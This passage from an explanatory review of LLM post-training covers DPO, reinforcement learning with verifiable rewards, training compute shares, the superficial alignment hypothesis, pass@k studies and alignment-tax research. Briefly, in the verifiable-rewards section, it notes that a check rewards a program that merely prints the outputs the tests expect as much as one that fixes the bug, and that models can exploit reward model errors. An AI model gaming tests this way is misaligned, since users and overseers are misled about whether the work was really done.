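Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of information. A pass or fail result provides at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If success is rare, failure is expected and conveys very little. At a success rate of one in 1,000, an attempt provides about 0.01 bits on average.

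Demonstrations avoid this problem because the labeller supplies the response, so the model doesn't have to find it. The less probable a demonstration is under the model, the higher the loss and the more strongly training raises its probability. This is a good reason to do instruction tuning first, because it makes acceptable responses common enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen.

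### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3, comes from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

This looks useless at first, because nobody can calculate Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. But Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two rewards. When one reward is subtracted from the other, Z disappears. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

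−log σ(β log [p_new(y_w | x) / p_old(y_w | x)] − β log [p_new(y_l | x) / p_old(y_l | x)])

Everything in it comes from the two language models, so developers can train on preference pairs directly, without using a reward model or generating responses during training.

The three-response example shows why this works. At β = 1, response C's probability rose from 0.05 to 0.21, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 1.44. Response B's rose from 0.25 to 0.39, for which the logarithm is 0.44. The difference between the logarithms is 1, which equals the gap between the two responses' rewards. The probabilities of a model trained to the optimum therefore encode the reward gaps, and DPO adjusts the probabilities until the gaps fit people's choices.

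Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a simpler version without it could cause the model's text to degenerate.

Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO can learn from preferred responses written by a person or another model, so it can promote a response that the model would almost never have written. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO works best when the pairs resemble the starting model's own output. When Rafailov and colleagues didn't have the model that had produced the pairs, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses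 to reduce the mismatch.

DPO's inventors tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's at its best temperature. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. The advantage was modest, but DPO was also much simpler to run. Its use in Olmo 3, at 32 billion parameters, shows that it remained practical for larger models.

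### Replacing preferences with checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the third step of InstructGPT's method, but an automatic check sets the reward to 1 or 0. The method therefore needs no human rankings and no reward model, whose errors the model being trained could exploit.

If developers keep the KL penalty, the formula still gives the best trade-off. At that optimum, the odds of passing are multiplied by exp(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25. A model that passed 25% of the time before training would then pass 95% of the time. One that passed 0.1% of the time would reach only about 5%, and sampling might well keep it from reaching even that.

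The check treats all passing responses alike, so the formula multiplies each of their probabilities by the same factor, whether a program fixes the bug or merely prints the outputs the tests expect. Which kind of program dominates after training depends on how likely each was at the start and which ones the model happens to sample.

Developers can use the same objective and much of the same software to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write working code, just by changing the reward, r(x, y). Checks are much harder to write for some goals than for others. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into its reasoning model o1, the training helped most in areas with verifiable answers.

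Human feedback is still part of this kind of training, but it can come from people using the model in their work instead of from labellers paid to rank responses, as InstructGPT's were. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, also trains its own models, called Composer. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a system that uses people's real interactions with the model as reward signals and releases an improved version several times a day.

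### Reinforcement learning's share of the computing

Reinforcement learning is no longer always a cheap final step. In June 2025, Patel and Kourabi still described AI companies' spending on it as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. Later figures from some developers are much higher.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used before. Post-training then took more computing than pretraining the base model had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor says 85% of the computing went into "additional training and RL", which would be 5.7 times as much as all the earlier training.

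The 85% figure probably overstates the share of reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining that model for the previous Composer before any reinforcement learning, so the "additional training" may include more pretraining too. Both figures are Cursor's own claims, without absolute amounts that others could check. Cursor is also unusual because it builds a specialised coding model on a base whose pretraining another company paid for.

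OpenAI may have relied on post-training in a similar way. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning produced 18 months of improvements. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, and its account doesn't give the share of computing that went to post-training. At the low end of the range, Ai2 spent about a sixth of the original Olmo 3 Think's training time on post-training.

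Research hasn't produced a simple rule for dividing a training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested small models by starting reinforcement learning at different points in pretraining, with the same total budget for each comparison. When the budget was small, spending most of it on pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weaker starting model. This is consistent with the idea that good responses have to be reasonably common before training can strengthen them. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning grew too.

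*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. In its simplified mathematical model, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. The budgets in the small-model experiments may have been too small for the share to fall, or the mathematical model may leave out something important. Neither result shows how a developer should divide the budget for a model thousands of times larger.

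The share of computing used for a training stage also doesn't measure how much the model learns from it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides the computing used in reinforcement learning into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model, and argues that researchers should report this split along with the total. Two developers could use the same amount of computing but update their models a very different number of times.

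Long attempts take a lot of computation and provide little information to learn from. Oxford Martin AIGI estimates that each token provides about 3 bits during most of pretraining. A reasoning problem might take 10,000 tokens to attempt and provide at most one bit at the end. Pretraining would then provide at least 30,000 times as much information per token. These bit counts describe how much a model could learn, not how much it does learn, and grading with partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt. The bits also differ in value, since learning whether its program worked is usually more useful to a model than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page.

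## Does fine-tuning add abilities or bring out those already there?

Post-training usually gives a model far less information than pretraining does, yet it can turn a model that answers a question with more questions into one that solves maths problems. Post-training may only elicit an ability the base model already had, or it may teach the model something new. If it only elicits existing abilities, then pretraining limits what any assistant built on a given base model can do, whether useful or dangerous.

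### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the view that fine-tuning brings out abilities a model already has. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, while alignment (instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it which formats to use when it interacts with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

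To test this, they fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the team wrote most of the rest. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as the response from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

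These are impressive results for 1,000 examples, but the 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 was still better most of the time. The test also suited the hypothesis, because planning a trip or speculating about alternate history has no single correct answer, and a fluent, well-organised response can win even if the model reasons poorly. LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Its training data included 13 examples of how to handle them, but it responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

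### How much the base model already agrees

The prompting experiments by Lin and colleagues support the same view, since three styled examples brought a base model close to its tuned version in clarity and helpfulness. They also had the tuned Llama-2-7B respond to 1,000 instructions and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the tuned model chose, given the same preceding text. The tuned model's choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

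The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The differences were also largest near the start of a response. Once a response has begun as an assistant would begin it, the base model mostly continues it the same way.

In *Response Tuning*, An and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on responses alone, without the requests that went with them. The models could still answer requests afterwards. Human evaluators accepted 84% of the responses from a 2-billion-parameter model and 90% of those from a 9-billion-parameter one. This is less surprising given Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a base model usually assigns a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction.

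Models trained on responses alone did perform worse than those trained on requests and responses together. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of 9-billion-parameter model, it chose the response-only one 40% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% when trained on responses alone and 51.0% when trained on pairs. For Gemma-2-9B, the gap on these problems was only about one point.

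### Reasoning keeps improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that such studies mainly tested the style of a chatbot. For *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of a single task, then tested them on maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance kept rising with the number of examples, D, and roughly followed a power law:

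accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but it hadn't flattened after a few hundred examples.

To separate style from reasoning, the team had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 training examples. Reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and then to the full set (7,500 for maths).

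They also gave Llama-3 8B 1,000 examples of one kind or the other, and tested both versions on GSM8K.

| Training examples | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the problems wrong. This is a good reason not to use preference comparisons like LIMA's as evidence about reasoning.

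Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, but their curves don't show that the base model lacked the ability to reason. They acknowledge that fine-tuned models may have improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. A model that can already solve a problem one time in five might need thousands of examples to solve it reliably. The two sides could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model had gained an ability.

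### Counting the missing information in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to settle what the hypothesis means in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They treat a task, T, as a range of inputs with a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

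C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

They then let the program use a model's parameters, written θ, without counting the length of the model itself:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would need code to interpret English and plan a solution. If it could call a good model, it might be little more than a prompt. The difference in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task. On this account, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

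No method can calculate the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest that reached each score. Some contained a prompt, some contained examples for fine-tuning the model first, and others contained changes to its parameters. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions. A token with a predicted probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes almost seven, so text to which the model assigns high probability adds very little to the program's length.

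The table shows some of the sizes found for pretrained Olmo 3 models. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Model and task | Score reached | Program size |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

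The three Olmo 3 models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any adaptation. They hadn't yet been through midtraining, the stage at which their developers added maths and instruction data. The small amount of adaptation required is therefore good evidence that ordinary pretraining had supplied most of what they needed.

Post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach high scores. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on instruction following. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues summarize this as less than a kilobyte, though 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes.

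This resolves much of the disagreement between LIMA and its critics. In the table, 545 bytes were enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72%, while the next six points required about 275 times as much information. A few examples can therefore produce most of the improvement, even though performance keeps rising with more examples. Whether adaptation counts as superficial depends on the score someone wants and the program size they call small, and the researchers deliberately don't pick a cut-off.

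But a short program can still be very hard to find, like the combination to a safe. The method measures the length of the finished program but not the work of producing it, so it doesn't show that a user could easily get the same performance from a base model.

It also leaves open whether post-training adds anything. Post-training raised the best GSM8K score of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.4% to 82.8%. This would be a new ability if the programs had brought out everything the pretrained model could do. They may not have, because all the measured program lengths are upper limits. The program that reached the best pretrained score was about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, and there could well be a shorter one. The post-training data also included training examples for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which probably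 accounts for part of the improvement.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can contain information that its answers don't use. Laubrock studied this by asking six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

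Post-training made these answers worse. Laubrock measured sensitivity with d′, the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for the two kinds of text. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means the model tends to get the order backwards. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average.

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this information. Post-training largely corrected those answers. This is elicitation much as Zhou and colleagues describe it, but the authorship results show that the same kind of training can also make a model use its information less well.

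The changes also went deeper than the word "superficial" suggests. Laubrock could follow the authorship judgments of two models through each stage of post-training. The change appeared during instruction tuning, and he traced it to the early layers by swapping layers between versions of the model. In another experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages. Even correct examples can therefore connect a model's information to the wrong answer on other kinds of text. Nobody else can repeat the authorship tests exactly, because Laubrock can't share the texts, but the test with true and false statements uses public data.

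### Many attempts at the same problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is harder to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It can greatly improve a model's accuracy on difficult maths and coding problems without showing the model how to solve them. To find out whether the base model could already solve these problems, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each one.

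They report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice, researchers don't know p. They make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a correct one:

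1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, if 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80% of the problems in a test, and no chance of solving the rest. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the others.

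| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 60% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
| 27 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

Training has made the model 15 times as accurate on a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. A user who asks once and can't check the answer is far better off with the tuned model. Someone with a reliable automatic check could get more solutions from the base model by running it 64 times and keeping the answers that pass.

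In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models. The tuned models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. When the researchers trained a model themselves, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They found a similar pattern for code and for maths problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

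Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition used in many of these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model did so for 23. In the much smaller AIME sample, the base model's reasoning was valid in five of the six cases they could judge. The coding results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

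The team concluded that the tuned models' reasoning was already present in the base models. This would fit the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty, which multiplies the probabilities of responses the base model could already give. They also measured how much probability the base model assigned to the tuned model's responses, and found that these resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. However, this check covered only two problems, with 16 responses to each, which is too few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

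Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses, gave a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems at every value of k after training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning, as LIMA's training was, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether a model gains an ability. Like a labeller's demonstrations, the stronger model's responses can contain solutions that the weaker model would almost never find by itself.

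A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Both times, the model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. About 24% of those answers were correct, so the model could already solve these problems before reinforcement learning.

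### A few decisive tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for exactly where reinforcement learning makes a difference. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model solve 120 AIME problems with some help from its tuned version. At each position, both models computed their most likely next token. If the two tokens differed, the program used the tuned model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

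The program used the tuned model's choice for about 4% of tokens, but this recovered 90.5% of the tuned model's improvement in accuracy over the base model. The base model scored 10.0%, the tuned model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%.

These results show that a few changed tokens can redirect a whole solution, because each one becomes part of the text that the model continues from. Lin and colleagues were therefore wrong to take the small share of changed tokens as a sign that alignment is superficial. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary content words, so they were not mainly matters of style.

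Style still had some effect. The tuned model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The tuned model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, because the rule didn't put the pauses where they helped.

Reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's likely responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested whether that could explain the improvement, using a method that favours whole responses to which the base model assigns high probability. On a maths benchmark easier than AIME, the method recovered 18% to 27% of reinforcement learning's improvement, depending on the model. It gave no consistent gain on AIME.

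They then ran the models hundreds of times on each AIME problem.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model needed 256 attempts to catch up with the tuned one, more than in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Some of its late successes may be luck, because this test marked only the final answers and the base model's answers were more varied. In 16 attempts it gave about 9.4 different answers, compared with 8.0 for the tuned model.

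At 256 attempts, the combination solved more problems than the tuned model by a statistically significant margin, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The tuned model may therefore have learned useful choices whose value its own pass@256 understates, perhaps because training also made its responses less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have found. A finite number of attempts can't show that a model would never find a solution.

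### Longer training and new combinations

The studies that find little or no new ability may not have trained their models for long enough. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond the abilities of its base. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run, which used about 16,000 processor-hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

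NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty but periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because the penalty would otherwise have increasingly limited further changes. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths and 54.8 in logic puzzles. However, these are pass@1 scores, which can rise a long way without the model solving any new problems, as the hypothetical example above shows. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, so some of the abilities that emerged may have come from those.

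*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that restarting training from an apparent plateau and continuing for 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient marking. The paper attributes this effect of longer training to a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning, and the larger effect of shorter training to formatting and elicitation.

Problems that the model never solves give it no training signal, however long the training runs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that most need new reasoning. It proposes using a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems and working up to harder ones.

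There is some evidence that reinforcement learning in stages can teach a model a new procedure. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial families of problems designed to require strategies unlike those in the model's earlier training, because with ordinary maths and code it is hard to rule out that the model has seen a similar solution before. Staged reinforcement learning brought the model to a 100% pass rate on one of these families. However, a single artificial family doesn't show how often ordinary training teaches new procedures.

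*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps that a model can already sometimes do, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it didn't produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts (0.3¹⁰), so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. If training on simpler problems raised each step to 90%, the model would solve the full problem 35% of the time.

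The base model could already do every step in this example, so one could call the result elicitation. But by any practical test the model has gained an ability, since 256 attempts by the base model would have had about a 0.15% chance of including a single success.

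## Does alignment training cost ability?

Training a model to behave well can reduce its other abilities, which researchers call an alignment tax, or improve them, which they call an alignment bonus. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if alignment reduced performance too much, people would turn to unaligned models that perform better. Published results range from a small gain to the loss of two-thirds of a model's accuracy, in part because the training and the measurements both differ.

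### A difference between two scores

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition. Let J be a model's average score on harmless problems, such as maths or coding. The tax is then

max(J before training − J after training, 0)

The scores from before and after alignment training have to come from the same model, because two different models also differ in size and pretraining data. If the score goes up after the training, the alignment tax is zero.

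Each version also needs a prompt that suits it. On DROP, a reading test whose questions often involve counting or arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT 15.2 when the prompt contained no solved examples (zero-shot). When the prompt contained several (few-shot), GPT-3 scored 35.3 and InstructGPT 33.3, which reduced the loss from 12.3 points to about 2. Wordier answers may explain some of the zero-shot loss, because DROP's score measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer.

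Some definitions of the tax include the claim that it is inevitable, which experiments should test. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines it as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause.

### InstructGPT's losses

Askell and colleagues made the first measurements in 2021, using a prompt rather than training. They wrote 14 conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and tested models with and without them as a prompt. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did much worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, but changes in the test's formatting made a far bigger difference. A prompt doesn't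 change a model's parameters, so the small models still had their original ability, but the prompt made them worse at using it. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

InstructGPT's training was a stronger intervention and reduced ability more. The table shows few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

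| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

RLHF alone reduced the model's translation score by a third. For the final InstructGPT, the team mixed in pretraining text, which removed the loss on SQuAD, turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain, and reduced the losses on DROP and translation. The final model scored well above GPT-3 on some benchmarks. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, it scored 76.5% and GPT-3 scored 61.4%.

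Ouyang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy, which was to strengthen the KL penalty meant to keep the model close to where it started. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference, and raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover. The likely reason is that the penalty measures change only on the responses the model writes during training. Customers rarely sent in reading tests, so the model could get worse at them with almost no penalty. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material than customers' prompts.

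Even with the mixed training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model went from ahead of GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP to slightly behind when the team trained it for twice as long.

### A bonus for large models

Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, without mixing in pretraining text. They then averaged the models' accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

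The small models lost ability, and the paper calls these losses "severe" taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every zero-shot test except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and did about as well as before on few-shot tests. Bai and colleagues called the gains alignment bonuses and concluded that alignment had "essentially no cost to performance".

The difference between the two kinds of test suggests that the bonus came mostly from drawing out knowledge the base model already had. Suppose a base model knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100, but without examples it responds to 15 of those with something other than an answer. It would score 65 on a zero-shot test and 80 on a few-shot test. Training that only taught it to answer when asked would raise the zero-shot score to 80 and leave the few-shot score unchanged. If the training had added knowledge, the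 few-shot score should have gone up too.

The coding results support this reading. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using feedback that contained hardly any code. The large models got better at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the 52-billion-parameter model still outperformed its base code model with 100 attempts per problem. But the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes models write worse code, RLHF gave no advantage.

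So the bonus depends on the prompt, just as the tax does, though it still helps anyone who types a plain question.

The small models' losses are harder to explain, because either their size or their training data could be the cause. Bai and colleagues point out in a footnote that they collected their feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled the large models' own text much more than the small models'. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

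### The safety tax in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in models that reason at length before answering. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, which another team had made by fine-tuning a Qwen model on written-out reasoning. That fine-tuning had also made the model far more willing to answer harmful questions, and safety training was supposed to fix that.

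The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. One set, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. The other, taken from a collection called SafeChain, contains long reasoning about each request. AIME and MATH500 test maths, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

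| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by about 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its 10-point drop on the AIME test amounts to three problems, because the test has only 30.

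Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training, but their results for two other models don't fit a simple exchange of ability for safety. After training on SafeChain, LIMO, another reasoning model built on Qwen, lost 8 points on GPQA, a science test, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on the same data. SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data resembling a model's own output harms its ability less. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

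The experiment had no comparison group trained on equally short but harmless examples. Five passes over 1,000 one-line thoughts on any subject could teach a model to think less about everything. The team also did not try to recover the lost accuracy with better prompts, so the model may have kept some of the ability. They used only supervised fine-tuning and left open whether reinforcement learning would do the same harm.

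### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the conjecture directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model above, rewrite existing safety examples in its own words. When a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they kept the original example instead. They then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting examples.

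Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are two other sets of about 1,000 safety examples.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
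| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the training data reduced the loss in average score in every case but never eliminated it. The loss fell from 39 points to 9 for DirectRefusal, but only from 17 to 14 for STAR-1. On s1.1-32B, with a slightly different set of tests, the original DirectRefusal lowered the average from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%.

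Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on maths problems rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's solutions became more like those it had written before safety training. The accuracy gain is good evidence that rewriting helps. The similarity of the solutions is weaker evidence about why it helps, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write something different whatever the cause. Rewriting probably also made DirectRefusal's identical one-line thoughts longer and more varied, which could help regardless of who wrote them.

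In one run, the loss of reasoning ability did disappear. Xie and colleagues combined the rewritten DirectRefusal examples with low-rank training, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The model averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, and 98.7% of its responses were safe. But the same low-rank training with the original wording left all three safety scores unchanged, so it had apparently taught the model almost nothing about refusing. Comparing the two runs therefore reveals little about the effect of the rewriting.

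Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had models write their own safety examples from scratch. Before each harmful prompt, they added an instruction telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A separate safety classifier removed any response that was still unsafe. They then trained the model on the remaining responses, without the instruction, and on its normal responses to harmless prompts.

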